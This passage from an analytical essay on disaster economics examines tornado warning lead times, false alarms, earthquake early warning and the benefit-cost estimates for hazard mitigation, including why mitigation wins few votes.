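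In *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, Sutter and Simmons (2010) extended their data to 2004, covering almost 21,000 tornadoes. They compared casualties at each lead time with those from unwarned tornadoes, adjusting for the tornado's strength, the time of day, the number of mobile homes and other differences.

| Warning issued before the tornado formed | Change in deaths | Change in injuries |
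|---|---|---|
| 1–5 minutes | −19% | −23% to −33% |
| 6–10 minutes | −51% | −23% to −33% |
| 11–15 minutes | −31% | −42% |
| 16–20 minutes | +57% | −23% to −33% |
| 21–30 minutes | +49% | −23% to −33% |
| 31 minutes or more | +11% | −44% |

Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* reports one suggestion for why longer warnings might lead to more deaths, which is that people with more time try to outrun the tornado by car when they would be safer at home. Some people surely do, but the figures don't fit this explanation well. Only 9 per cent of tornado deaths from 1985 to 2007 were in vehicles. If driving were the main cause, injuries should also rise with longer warnings, and deaths should be highest after the longest ones, when the most people have time to leave. Instead, injuries fell at every lead time, and the increase in deaths was smallest beyond half an hour.

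Chance is a better explanation. Only 347 of the tornadoes in the longer dataset killed anyone, and 41 of those caused half of all deaths. In the 2008 study, the increase beyond 15 minutes depended on five tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter described it as not robust.

The deadliest tornadoes tend to get long warnings because they often come in large outbreaks. The economists allowed for strength using the six-point Fujita scale, but an F5 tornado is expected to kill ten times as many people as an F4, so large differences could remain within a single category. Nobody knows how many people those tornadoes would have killed without a warning. In 1987, a tornado in Saragosa, Texas, killed 30 people after an official lead time of 22 minutes, but many residents effectively had no warning because they watched Spanish-language television, which didn't broadcast it.

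Longer warnings therefore probably don't increase deaths, but there is no good evidence that they prevent more of them. Taking cover is quick, and most people who are going to hear a warning hear it soon. Black and Ashley, in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, cite an estimate that automatic phone calls and special alarm radios can reach about 90 per cent of people within ten minutes, against 40 per cent for sirens and 10 per cent for the media. The 15-minute figure is also only a rough guide to how much time a family needs, because the official lead time starts before they hear the warning and ends when the tornado forms, which may be well before it reaches their street.

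From 2000 to 2004, 46 per cent of tornadoes came with five minutes' warning or less. Sutter and Simmons estimated that giving all of these the best lead time would cut deaths by another 21 per cent and injuries by 15 per cent. Their earlier work on Doppler radar suggests that such gains are possible. The radars, which the National Weather Service installed at its offices between 1992 and 1997, raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35 to 60 per cent and the average lead time from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes. Expected deaths fell by 45 per cent.

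But many people die despite a warning. Black and Ashley found that a warning was in force in the county for about three-quarters of the 1,136 tornado deaths they examined from 1986 to 2007. Some of these people never heard the warning, and some had nowhere safe to go. Mobile homes made up under 8 per cent of American housing but accounted for 43 per cent of tornado deaths. For their residents, a shelter in the mobile home park may be worth more than another five minutes of warning.

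### False alarms and tornadoes

About three in four tornado warnings in 2004 were false alarms. To test whether false alarms affect casualties, Sutter and Simmons calculated the share of false alarms in each state over the 12 months before each tornado. Where the share was 12 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), expected deaths were 10 per cent higher and injuries 9 per cent higher. Black and Ashley report that in Sutter and Simmons's 2009 study, the same kind of increase raised deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 13 to 32 per cent.

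This is better evidence than the study of Japanese floods that compared four prefectures, because it covers thousands of tornadoes and measures false alarms before the event. But Sutter and Simmons infer from the casualties that people stopped responding, and didn't observe anyone ignoring a siren. States with many false alarms may also differ in other ways. If the effect is real, it adds to the harm from the extra false alarms that come with earlier warnings.

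Unnecessary warnings also waste time. An average tornado warning lasted 41 minutes and covered a county of 98,000 people. With about 3,500 warnings a year, Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, which Sutter and Simmons valued at $3 billion. This is almost two-thirds of their total yearly cost of tornadoes, and nearly three times the property damage. The $3 billion is an upper estimate, because it assumes everybody under a warning stops what they are doing.

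In October 2007 the National Weather Service began warning only the area near the storm instead of the whole county, which cut the area under warning by 70 to 75 per cent in tests. If half of the people under the old warnings had taken shelter, the change would save about $1 billion a year, without shortening the notice for anyone in the tornado's path.

### Brakes, doors and drills

Hesitation can use up all of an eight-second warning, while a few minutes of it hardly matters with a day's warning. Minson and colleagues give the example of a user who needs 3 seconds to act and a system that takes 2 seconds to deliver the alert. The system can help that person only if an ideal system could give them at least 5 seconds of warning.

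Responding faster also extends the area in which a warning works. In the worked example, the alert goes out 6.7 seconds after the earthquake begins. A person who needs 8 seconds to understand it and get under a table is safe only if they are at least 51 kilometres from the epicentre. If practice cuts this to 4 seconds, the distance falls to 37 kilometres. Each second saved brings the boundary 3.5 kilometres closer to the epicentre, where the shaking is usually stronger.

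Automatic systems save the most time because nobody has to read a message or decide what to do. The Californian railways BART and Metrolink already slow their passenger trains automatically when an alert arrives. To estimate the value of slowing BART trains, Rabinovici and the Berkeley team divided the network into 112 segments, calculated when an alert would reach each one in every relevant earthquake, and weighted the benefits by each earthquake's probability. The benefit depends on the train's speed and its distance from the epicentre. Fire stations can also open their doors automatically before shaking jams them shut, and a false alert does almost no harm.

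An automatic system also acts on false alerts, so its owner has to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before it acts. A railway can set a low threshold because a train that slows down for a false alert can soon speed up again. The operator of a reactor may reasonably decide not to connect the reactor to the alert system at all.

People need rehearsal partly because their first impulse may be dangerous. Many of the 120 people who died in the 1933 Long Beach earthquake had run outside, where debris from collapsing walls killed them. In the 2003 San Simeon earthquake, two people died trying to leave a collapsing building, while rescuers later brought out those who had stayed inside. A warning could make things worse if it sends untrained people running for the door. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat training as a precondition for saving lives with a Californian system.

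Drills cost little, and alerts for weak shaking can serve as extra drills. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning! New Study Examines Safety Potentials and Limits* (2018) suggests other simple habits to practise, such as putting down a saw or stepping back from warehouse shelves. Schools seem an obvious place to start, because the Berkeley team found that children are better than adults at dropping to the floor and taking cover. The team put the benefit of a loudspeaker alert at $272 per pupil per earthquake, under the same conditions as for phones. In 2025 such alerts covered fewer than 2 per cent of children in California's public schools, and the main barriers were not financial.

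## Where do the claims that mitigation repays several times its cost come from?

Even with a day's warning, people can do little to protect the walls and floors of a house, so most savings on buildings have to come from mitigation. The best-known American estimates put those savings at between $4 and $15 per dollar spent. Engineers simulated future disasters to get estimates of $4, $6 and $11. Two social scientists used damage records to estimate $15, and a business lobby got $13 by adding an economic forecast to the $6 estimate.

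Federal mitigation grants return almost $6 per dollar if analysts count all the estimated benefits, but about $2 if they count only avoided property damage.

### The 2005 study for Congress

Congress wanted to know how much future loss FEMA's mitigation grants would prevent. In 2005, the Multihazard Mitigation Council, part of the National Institute of Building Sciences, estimated in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* that the grants saved an average of about $4 per dollar. The study covered grants made from 1993 to 2003 to protect against floods, hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. The council also expected these grants to save more than 220 lives and prevent almost 4,700 injuries over about 50 years.

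The researchers took a stratified sample of the grants, sorting them into groups and drawing some from each so that no important group was left out. For each sampled project, they estimated the expected losses with and without the work, often using Hazus, FEMA's disaster-loss software. They then applied the sample's results to all the grants.

Rose and colleagues (2007) published the results in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of FEMA Hazard Mitigation Grants*. The overall benefit-cost ratio was about 4, but it ranged from 1.5 for earthquakes to 5.1 for floods. This difference makes sense because rivers flood the same low ground repeatedly, while a strengthened building may never be hit by a strong earthquake. The benefits of the earthquake grants exceeded their cost only when the researchers counted avoided deaths and injuries as well as savings on property.

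FEMA paid for this study of its own grants, which is a reason to check the assumptions. But five professors oversaw the work and a separate team reviewed it, so FEMA's interest is not a reason to dismiss the result.

According to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018), people soon used the figure of 4 to justify every kind of mitigation, despite specific guidance that it applied only to projects with FEMA grants.

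### How 4 to 1 became 6 to 1

The Institute published a second, larger study in stages from 2017 to 2019. It covered 23 years of grants from FEMA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Economic Development Administration. The grants cost $27.4 billion, and the researchers expected them to save $157.9 billion, or $5.76 per dollar spent.

The increase from 4 to 6 followed changes in the study's scope and assumptions, so it doesn't show that mitigation had become more effective. The researchers added two agencies' grants, used a newer flood model, and assumed that buildings last 75 years instead of 50. They also counted benefits that the first study left out, including post-traumatic stress and insurers' overheads and profits. The Multihazard Mitigation Council's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves 2017 Interim Report* (2017) normally uses a discount rate of 2.2 per cent, close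 to the cost of borrowing. At that rate, the change from 50 to 75 years alone makes a constant yearly saving worth 21 per cent more.

The researchers extrapolated the $157.9 billion from samples. For floods, they multiplied the sampled projects' return of about $7 per dollar by the $11.5 billion spent on all flood grants to get $82 billion. For wildfire, only 25 grants had enough data to analyse.

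The National Institute of Building Sciences breaks the total into $68.1 billion for deaths, injuries and trauma, $58.1 billion for property, $12.9 billion for living expenses and direct business interruption, $10.5 billion for insurance costs, $6.3 billion for knock-on losses to other businesses, and $2 billion for lost public services. There are large differences between hazards within this total, which we can see by recalculating the ratios with fewer benefits.

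| Grants against | Cost | All benefits | Without deaths, injuries and trauma | Property alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | $11.5 billion | 7.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Wind | $13.6 billion | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Earthquakes | $2.2 billion | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Wildfire | $0.06 billion | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| All four | $27.4 billion | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Flood grants mostly fund the purchase and demolition of houses that would otherwise flood, so the avoided property damage alone covers their cost. Half of the money went to wind measures such as tornado shelters and storm shutters, where 89 per cent of the benefit comes from avoiding deaths, injuries and trauma. It is fair to count these benefits, because tornado shelters are meant to protect people. But this means that the wind result, and much of the overall ratio of 6, depends on how many people the researchers expect the measures to protect.

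That estimate looks doubtful. The $68.1 billion is the value of avoiding about 600 deaths, 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress and 1 million injuries. Even at the transport department's current value of $14.2 million per life, 600 deaths come to $8.5 billion. The remaining nearly $60 billion must come almost entirely from the injuries, at about $60,000 each. In the 2005 study, about 21 injuries are avoided for every life saved, compared with almost 1,700 in the later one. The later study covers more grants and a longer period, but that can't explain why the number of injuries avoided rose about 200-fold while the number of deaths avoided less than tripled. The later study may count many more minor injuries, but then $60,000 seems a high average.

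The ratios also depend on the discount rate. A saving of $1 a year for 75 years is worth $36.57 today at 2.2 per cent and $14.20 at 7 per cent. If the benefits arrive evenly over the 75 years, the three overall ratios change as follows.

| Benefits counted | At 2.2% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Without deaths, injuries and trauma | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Property alone | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The Institute is therefore probably right that the grants remain worthwhile at the higher discount rates the White House budget office has used. But the margin is much smaller than 6 to 1 suggests, and at 7 per cent the property damage avoided is worth less than the grants cost.

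According to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), the housing department paid for the final report and the other two agencies helped pay for earlier editions, so all three funded a study of their own grants. The study also assessed the work of other sponsors, including the International Code Council's model building codes and the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety's standard for hurricane-resistant houses. The National Institute of Building Sciences states that the funders provided data and expertise and that the study was independent of them.

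### Building codes and retrofits

The highest of the Institute's headline ratios, 11 to 1, is for modern building codes. The Institute compared two versions of all the buildings that Americans put up in one year, one built to the 2018 model codes and the other built as it would have been in 1990. The modern version costs $1.2 billion more and saves $13 billion over the life of the buildings. The ratio is 6 to 1 for river floods, 10 to 1 for hurricane winds and 12 to 1 for earthquakes.

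The $11 figure is therefore the combined return on 28 years of code improvements. A town that still builds as it did in 1990 might get a similar return, but one that already follows the 2015 code has most of the benefit and can't expect $11 for each dollar it spends on the next edition.

For buildings that go beyond the 2015 codes, the ratio is 4, counting only places where the extra work would save more than it costs. Stronger earthquake design met that condition in about 400 American counties, and the researchers left out the 2,700 or so where the existing code was already enough. They counted the cost of a special wildfire code in only about 10,000 of the 47,870 census blocks they examined. A state that imposed the same rules everywhere would therefore get a lower ratio.

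Returns also fall as the standard rises. The 2015 code requires new houses on the most exposed coasts to stand one foot above the expected flood level. In Texas, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences, building them one foot higher than the code requires returns about $20 per dollar spent. Building them seven feet higher, the most at which the last foot still repays its cost, returns $9 per dollar on average. If each foot costs the same, the last six feet return about $7 per dollar, and the seventh foot alone returns much less.

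The researchers also estimated that spending $520 billion on retrofits, meaning improvements to existing private buildings, would save $2.2 trillion, again about 4 to 1. Returns vary widely between measures. Strapping a water heater to the frame of a house prevents fires after earthquakes and returns $24 per dollar, while strapping down a television returns $2. Raising existing houses above flood level, as in the invented town by the river, also returns about $2.

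The overall ratio for retrofits depends heavily on one uncertain cost. Protecting 2.5 million homes against wildfire might cost $72,000 each, for a ratio of 2, or $16,000 each, for a ratio of 8. The Institute used the higher cost in its headline figure. With the lower cost, the ratio for all retrofits would be about 6.5.

The flood part of the estimate looks too high. In it, retrofits prevent $970 billion of property damage to a little over a million older houses. Without discounting, that is up to $13,000 per house every year for 75 years, and discounting would make the yearly figure higher. Yet buying out a house costs less than $200,000 on average. Some houses do flood badly every few years, but a million houses would have to average that much damage a year. The model probably overstates either how often these houses flood or how much each flood costs.

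The study's last ratio, also 4 to 1, is for utilities and transport. It comes from case studies of 12 grants and some Californian projects, with individual ratios as high as 31 to 1. Since these cases aren't a representative sample, their average is weak evidence of what mitigation would return for another water plant or bridge.

Single success stories are even weaker evidence, because people rarely write about companies that prepared for earthquakes that never came. The brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening its plant in Van Nuys, California, shortly before the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and the Institute reports that this saved $2 billion, or about $180 per dollar spent.

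### Fifteen dollars, from county damage records

The $15 estimate uses losses from real disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) mainly studied which kinds of disaster spending voters reward, but they also examined whether the spending worked. They combined federal spending records with a database of property and crop damage in more than 3,000 counties.

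They call the spending "preparedness", but most of what they describe, such as flood control works and grants to reduce future damage, would count as mitigation here. They also include emergency planning and training for firefighters. When they looked separately at the programmes meant to improve disaster response, they found no clear effect on damage, but the margin of error is wide enough that those programmes could have worked as well as the rest.

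Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, testing whether damage in one presidential election cycle was lower if the county had received more money in the previous two. They also controlled for earlier damage, because governments often spend more after a disaster, and a very bad period is usually followed by a quieter one even if the money has no effect.

They found that 1 per cent more spending led to 0.105 per cent less damage. Economists call the 0.105 an elasticity. To convert it into dollars, Healy and Malhotra used two national averages. Damage was $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105 per cent of it is $49.4 million. Spending over the previous two cycles was $670 million, so 1 per cent of it is $6.7 million. The saving in one cycle is therefore

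$49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37 per dollar

A flood wall goes on preventing damage in later cycles, so Healy and Malhotra added those savings too. They assumed 4 per cent interest a year, which comes to 17 per cent over a four-year cycle, and 6 per cent depreciation a year, which comes to 26 per cent. Each cycle's saving is then worth about 68 per cent as much as the one before. The discounted savings are $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, and they add up to

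$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

Including the later cycles doubles the estimate, but their value depends on the depreciation rate. Healy and Malhotra based their 6 per cent rate on a study of physical capital in American manufacturing. An earth bank might last longer than factory equipment, while the benefit of training could disappear when the trained people leave. If depreciation is 15 per cent a year, the $15 estimate falls to about $7.

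The elasticity estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.042, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.19, and the return ranges from roughly $3 to $27. If we combine the low end with the faster depreciation, the return falls to about $1.50.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Healy and Malhotra's standard errors in this part of the paper allow for links between different years in the same county but not between neighbouring counties. One hurricane can damage dozens of counties at once, so the data contain fewer than 9,332 independent observations. When they analysed votes, they grouped counties by state and year, which deals with much of this problem.

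The conversion into dollars has its own weaknesses. It applies the elasticity to damage in the whole country, but only 35 per cent of counties received any of this money in a typical cycle. A 1 per cent increase would add nothing to the other counties' funding, so they could benefit only if spending in neighbouring counties protected them. If the counties that received money suffered two-thirds of the damage, the return would be about $10 instead of $15. The estimate also leaves out what states spent alongside the federal government, which makes mitigation look cheaper than it was. But it leaves out deaths and injuries too, so the full benefit could be larger.

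Healy and Malhotra warn that their estimate is an average. If the government funds the most urgent projects first, the best project it has neglected will return somewhat less than that. Their elasticity gives a rough idea of how quickly returns might fall as spending grows. If the elasticity stayed the same at every level of spending, doubling the budget would reduce damage by only 7 per cent, and the return on the next dollar would drop from $15 to about $7. At around 12 times the original budget, the next dollar would break even. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data and shouldn't be used to set a budget, but it suggests that the $15 return is specific to a small programme, one that spent only a little over $100 million a year.

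### Thirteen dollars, with the 6 inside it

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Climate Resiliency Report*, which the business lobby produced with its foundation and the insurer Allstate, raised the claimed saving to $13 per dollar. Its model takes the Institute's $6 as given and adds $7 for the local economic activity that a town keeps because the disaster does less damage.

The calculation starts with an imagined disaster, such as a hurricane that does $130 billion of damage in Miami. Preventing half of that damage would save $65 billion. At $6 saved per dollar invested, this would take $10.8 billion. An economic model then estimates that Miami would lose $26.4 billion less in production after the smaller disaster. The last column below divides the production saved by the investment for the five disasters the Chamber describes in detail.

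| Disaster | Investment | Local production saved | Production saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, Miami | $10.8 billion | $26.4 billion | $2.40 |
| Earthquake, San Diego | $833 million | $5.8 billion | $6.90 |
| Tornado, Nashville | $83 million | $683 million | $8.20 |
| Drought and heat wave, Redding | $83 million | $68 million | $0.80 |
| Wildfire, Santa Fe | $83 million | $45 million | $0.50 |

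The $7 is the median of 25 such cases. In the two smallest places, Redding and Santa Fe, the production saved is worth less than the investment.

The larger problem is that the model assumes the disaster will happen. The Institute's $6 is an average over all the disasters that might strike, including the possibility that none does, so adding $7 to it combines an expected saving with one that occurs only if the disaster happens. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected value of the $7 over 75 years, at a 2.2 per cent discount rate, is about $2.60.

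The Chamber also treats the whole $6 as savings on damage and clean-up costs, although the Institute's figure includes about $2.50 for deaths, injuries and trauma and only about $2.10 for property. If each dollar prevents $2.10 of property damage, saving $65 billion in Miami would require spending about $31 billion, more than the value of the production it would save. The same correction would reduce the national claim from $13 to between $4 and $5, even if the disaster were certain.

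Lost local production may not be a loss to the whole country either. When a family leaves Miami and finds work in Atlanta, Miami's economy shrinks and Atlanta's grows. FEMA doesn't count such regional changes, so a town couldn't claim most of this benefit in a grant application.

A follow-up, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beyond the Payoff* (2025), claims that each dollar not invested could cost between $7 and $33 in lost economic activity, assuming the disaster strikes in 2035. The hurricane figure, $7.84, is the sum of $13.2 billion in extra lost production and $60 billion in extra damage, divided by the $9.3 billion not invested. Most of it is physical damage, and lost production alone comes to $1.40 per dollar.

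The $33 is for drought, which the Institute didn't study, so the Chamber used the $6 as a rough approximation. In that scenario, cutting $1 million of spending over ten years increases lost production by $570 million. Cutting the last million dollars from any plausible programme would do less harm than that.

Allstate pays claims when houses are damaged, so it gains when somebody else pays to protect them. The $13 figure may still be right, but it needs more independent support than its sponsors have provided.

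### Comparing the ratios

The table lists each figure with the method used to estimate it. The federal agencies and trade bodies named above paid for the Institute's studies, and the Chamber and Allstate produced their own. Healy and Malhotra worked at universities.

| Study | Measures and hazards | Return per dollar | Method | Benefits counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihazard Mitigation Council, 2005, and Rose and colleagues | FEMA grants | 4 overall; earthquakes 1.5, floods 5.1 | Sample of grants, simulated disasters | Property, business interruption, deaths and injuries, some environmental and historic benefits |
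| National Institute of Building Sciences | Grants from three federal agencies | 6 overall; floods 7, wind 5, earthquakes 3, wildfire 3 | Sample of grants, simulated disasters | As in 2005, plus trauma, insurance costs, and search and rescue |
| National Institute of Building Sciences | 2018 building codes instead of 1990 practice | 11 overall; river floods 6, hurricane wind 10, earthquakes 12 | Simulated disasters, one year of new buildings | Mostly property and business interruption; casualties for earthquakes |
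| National Institute of Building Sciences | Building beyond the 2015 codes | 4 overall; river floods 5, storm surge 7, hurricane wind 5, earthquakes 4, wildfire 4 | Simulated disasters, only where the work pays | Property, business interruption, insurance costs, casualties |
| National Institute of Building Sciences | Retrofits of private buildings | 4 overall; floods 6, wind 6, earthquakes 13, wildfire 2 | Simulated disasters | Property, living expenses, business interruption, casualties |
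| Healy and Malhotra | Federal preparedness spending, all natural hazards | 15; range about 3 to 27 | Regression on past damage by county | Property and crops |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Unspecified investment before 25 imagined disasters | 13 | The Institute's 6 plus an economic model | The Institute's benefits plus local economic activity |

It is fairest to compare the simulations with the damage records on property alone, because Healy and Malhotra counted only property and crop damage. Counting only property, the federal grants return $2.10 per dollar spent, and the flood grants return $4.60. The flood figure is the closer match because much of the spending that Healy and Malhotra studied went to flood protection, while the federal grants include billions of dollars for tornado shelters and other measures not meant to save property.

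The simulated return of $4.60 is less than a third of Healy and Malhotra's central estimate but within their range. A return of $3 to $5 in avoided property damage per dollar of flood mitigation would therefore fit both kinds of evidence. It would still be an average over projects that officials had already chosen.

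## If mitigation pays so well, why is so little spent on it?

From 1985 to 2010, the US federal government put 3 per cent of its disaster spending into preparedness and 97 per cent into relief, according to *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a press release from Washington University in St. Louis. "Preparedness" here follows Healy and Malhotra's broad definition, which includes flood works and other mitigation. If a dollar of mitigation prevents even $3 of damage, this split looks like a large and long-running mistake.

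Spending on mitigation is low partly because it returns less than the published ratios suggest, and partly because the people who decide on it don't receive the savings. The first reason probably accounts for most of the apparent underspending.

### What the 3 per cent counts

The share of disaster spending that goes to preparedness depends on what counts as preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that from 1985 to 2004 the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, so preparedness made up 6 per cent of the total. Their per-person figures show how spending on each changed.

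| Three years before the election of | Relief | Preparedness, without grants to fire departments | Preparedness, with those grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Most of the fire department grants were a response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Excluding the grants, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief to less than one cent. Until 2000, though, preparedness spending hardly changed, and the ratio fell because relief grew so much.

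Other estimates of mitigation spending are much larger. The National Institute of Building Sciences studied $27.4 billion of federal grants over 23 years, or about $1.2 billion a year. That is six times Healy and Malhotra's figure, partly because it covers different programmes and later years. Local governments also pay. Petkov (2021), in *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation*, estimated that counties on the US coast fund about half of their public mitigation from their own budgets, although the budget category behind this estimate includes some work unrelated to disasters. The Institute also estimates that modern building codes add $1.2 billion a year to the cost of new buildings. Owners pay for that, so it doesn't appear in any federal budget.

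A low share for mitigation also doesn't prove that the government spends too little on it. A country may want to help flood victims whether or not doing so saves money. The case for more mitigation depends on how much the next dollar would save, and the best evidence on that comes from places that spent money on mitigation and were later hit by storms.

### What happened to losses afterwards

Petkov studied 904 coastal counties in 14 states from 2000 to 2020. High-risk counties both spend more on mitigation and lose more to disasters, so a simple comparison would make mitigation look harmful. Petkov therefore trained a machine-learning model to predict each county's losses from 70 variables, such as past hurricanes and the share of homes in flood zones. Petkov then grouped counties in the same state with similar predicted losses, incomes and populations, and compared the biggest spenders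 in each group with the rest.

The loss figures come from insurance claims, disaster loans and federal damage inspections, which are tied to particular counties. This avoids a weakness of the national damage database that Healy and Malhotra used, which often splits a regional loss evenly among the affected counties.

| Counties and spending | Saved per dollar |
|---|---|
| All counties, in the following five-year period | $1.13 |
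| All counties, over 20 years | about $3 |
| Medium-risk counties, over 20 years | about $2.50 |
| Low-risk counties | about $0.50 |
| High-risk counties, all public spending | no detectable saving |
| High-risk counties, moderate federal spending | $57 |
| Medium-risk counties, high county spending | $9 |

The first two rows are the most useful. When Petkov matched counties on risk alone, the short-term saving was only 60 cents, so the result depends a good deal on which counties count as alike. The $3 figure is also not discounted for the delay before the savings arrive. If they come 5, 10 and 15 years after the spending, a 7 per cent discount rate reduces them to about $1.50.

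The $57 figure is hard to believe. It comes from a small group of counties with moderate federal spending, and counties with high federal spending show no such consistent benefit. More spending should not protect a county less, so chance is the most likely explanation.

Petkov's working paper also describes the losses inconsistently, in one place as a five-year average and in another as a five-year total. The spending is a yearly average, so the ratios make sense only if the losses are averages too. If they are totals, every figure in the table is five times too high.

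If these figures are averages, the $3 agrees fairly well with the simulations, which gave $2.10 in avoided property damage for federal grants of all kinds. It need not contradict Healy and Malhotra's $15 either, because returns should be lower where people have already done more mitigation. Petkov's counties spend about 10 per cent as much on mitigation as they lose to severe weather, while the federal programmes in Healy and Malhotra's older study spent the equivalent of about 1 per cent of the damage.

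Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber (2017) found a similar pattern for hurricane losses alone. In *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses*, they report that spending 1 per cent more on mitigation and planning reduced damage by 0.21 per cent, while spending 1 per cent more on recovery and clean-up reduced it by 0.12 per cent. They describe the return on mitigation as almost twice as high. But FEMA spends several times more on recovery, so a 1 per cent increase in mitigation spending costs far fewer dollars, and the advantage of mitigation per dollar should be even larger.

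Petkov reports a result of $1.15 saved per dollar spent, which sounds low because it compares one year's savings with all of a county's accumulated spending. If the saving recurred for ten years, it would be worth about $8 per dollar spent at a 7 per cent discount rate.

Some projects do seem to lose money. Petkov cites a $261 million dune at Harvey Cedars, New Jersey, which saved roughly a fifth of its cost in a storm expected once in 700 years. The rise in house prices behind the dune suggests that buyers value it at 65 cents per dollar spent. In New Orleans, a levee able to withstand the strongest hurricanes would cost $10 billion, but residents would pay less than $200 million for it. The amount they would pay understates the levee's value, since residents don't bear all the losses from a flood. Even so, the two cases suggest that a very high standard of protection can cost much more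 than it saves.

### Houses in the path of a fire

Wildfire building codes provide a cleaner test, because a fire often reaches old and new houses on the same day. *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026) uses data on American homes exposed to wildfires since 2000. It compares houses of different ages and in places with different rules to separate the effect of California's codes from the general advantage of a newer house.

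California homes built under the codes after 2008 were 40 per cent less likely to burn down in a wildfire than homes built in 1990, according to NBER's *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022), a summary of an earlier draft. The codes also helped neighbouring houses survive, presumably because fire was less likely to spread from house to house.

This is strong evidence that the codes work, but the return also depends on how often fires come. Suppose an older house has a 40 per cent chance of burning down when a fire reaches it, and the code cuts this to 24 per cent. For a $500,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance each year of a fire reaching it, the code saves an average of $400 a year, worth about $10,000 over 50 years at a 3.1 per cent discount rate. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the 50-year saving is worth only about $2,000, so the same fireproof roof could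 be worth its cost in one valley but not in the next.

### Reviews of many studies, and how projects get into them

Two reviews of case studies from around the world, Shreve and Kelman (2014) and Mechler (2016), support the claim that reducing disaster risk pays. According to Petkov's summary, Mechler found that benefits averaged four times the cost. This is close to the result of the American simulations, but an average of published cases can be too high for two reasons.

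The first is how officials choose projects. Suppose FEMA receives 100 applications, each of which would save $1 per dollar spent. The engineers can't know this, and they estimate $0.50 for half of the projects and $1.50 for the rest. FEMA requires a ratio of at least 1.0, so it funds only the 50 with the overestimates. The programme appears to return $1.50 per dollar when it only breaks even, even though nobody has cheated. The National Institute of Building Sciences partly avoided this problem by making its own estimates for the grants it sampled, but its engineers may have made some of the same errors as the applicants about how often a river floods.

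The second reason is publication bias. A town that calculates a ratio of 0.6 for a flood wall will probably drop the plan without publishing the result, while an agency with a ratio of 6 has good reason to publish. It is hard to tell how much this raises the average. This bias affects county studies such as Petkov's less, because their data include losses in towns whose projects failed.

### The levee effect

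A levee can also become less valuable by encouraging people to build behind it. The invented river town had expected annual damage of $1 million, of which $800,000 came from small and medium floods and $200,000 from a large flood with a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent. If a levee stopped the small and medium floods, the calculation in the grant application would show a saving of $800,000 a year.

But the low ground now looks safe, and over 30 years developers build on it until it has five times as many houses. The large flood would then do $200 million of damage instead of $40 million. That raises its expected damage to $1 million a year, as much as the town faced from all floods before it had a levee.

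Those new houses have some value, since people want to live near a river. If the owners bore the full risk and still chose to build, the growth could count as a benefit of the levee. It becomes a problem when buyers don't know about the risk or expect somebody else to pay for the damage.

An earlier draft of the hurricane study, *The Effects of Adaptation Measures on Hurricane Induced Property Losses* (Davlasheridze, 2013), found signs of the levee effect across 864 counties. Large structural and infrastructure projects were associated with higher property losses, while planning, awareness and warning projects were associated with the largest reductions. Counties with effective building code enforcement lost an average of $2 million less. Davlasheridze suggests that the structures may have encouraged building or failed in storms beyond their design, or that the new infrastructure may have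 added to the property at risk. It is also possible that counties expecting the worst storms built the most, so the result is consistent with the levee effect but doesn't prove it.

Better warnings may have a similar effect. Davlasheridze cites Sadowski and Sutter, who argue that as hurricanes became less deadly, more people were willing to put expensive property in their way. Over the 20th century, American hurricane deaths per decade fell by a factor of 35, while damage rose by a factor of 39. Growth in population and wealth would have raised damage anyway, so a feeling of safety can account for only part of the increase.

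### What voters reward

Even a project with a good return may not win votes for the politician who funds it. Healy and Malhotra tested this with county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more federal disaster money in the previous three years, after controlling for the damage, the party's earlier vote there and the national result.

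Relief spending won votes for the president's party, whose vote share was about 0.8 percentage points higher in a county that received $10 per person instead of $1. That works out at roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending won no votes, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as that of the same percentage increase in relief.

Voters rewarded payments to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, so who received the money mattered. Delay does not seem to explain why mitigation won no votes. A levee takes years to finish, by which time another president may take the credit, but voters gave no reward even for projects that started and ended within one presidential term. They gave none for especially large projects either.

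The finding may therefore depend more on whether people receive the money directly than on whether it is spent before or after a disaster. Preparedness money rarely goes to individuals, and the estimate for the part that does is too imprecise to be useful. Voters might well reward a president who paid to raise their own houses above flood level.

Politicians seem to respond to these incentives. Counties where the president's party had won one percentage point more of the vote at the last election received 1.8 per cent more relief. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

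### What voters say they want

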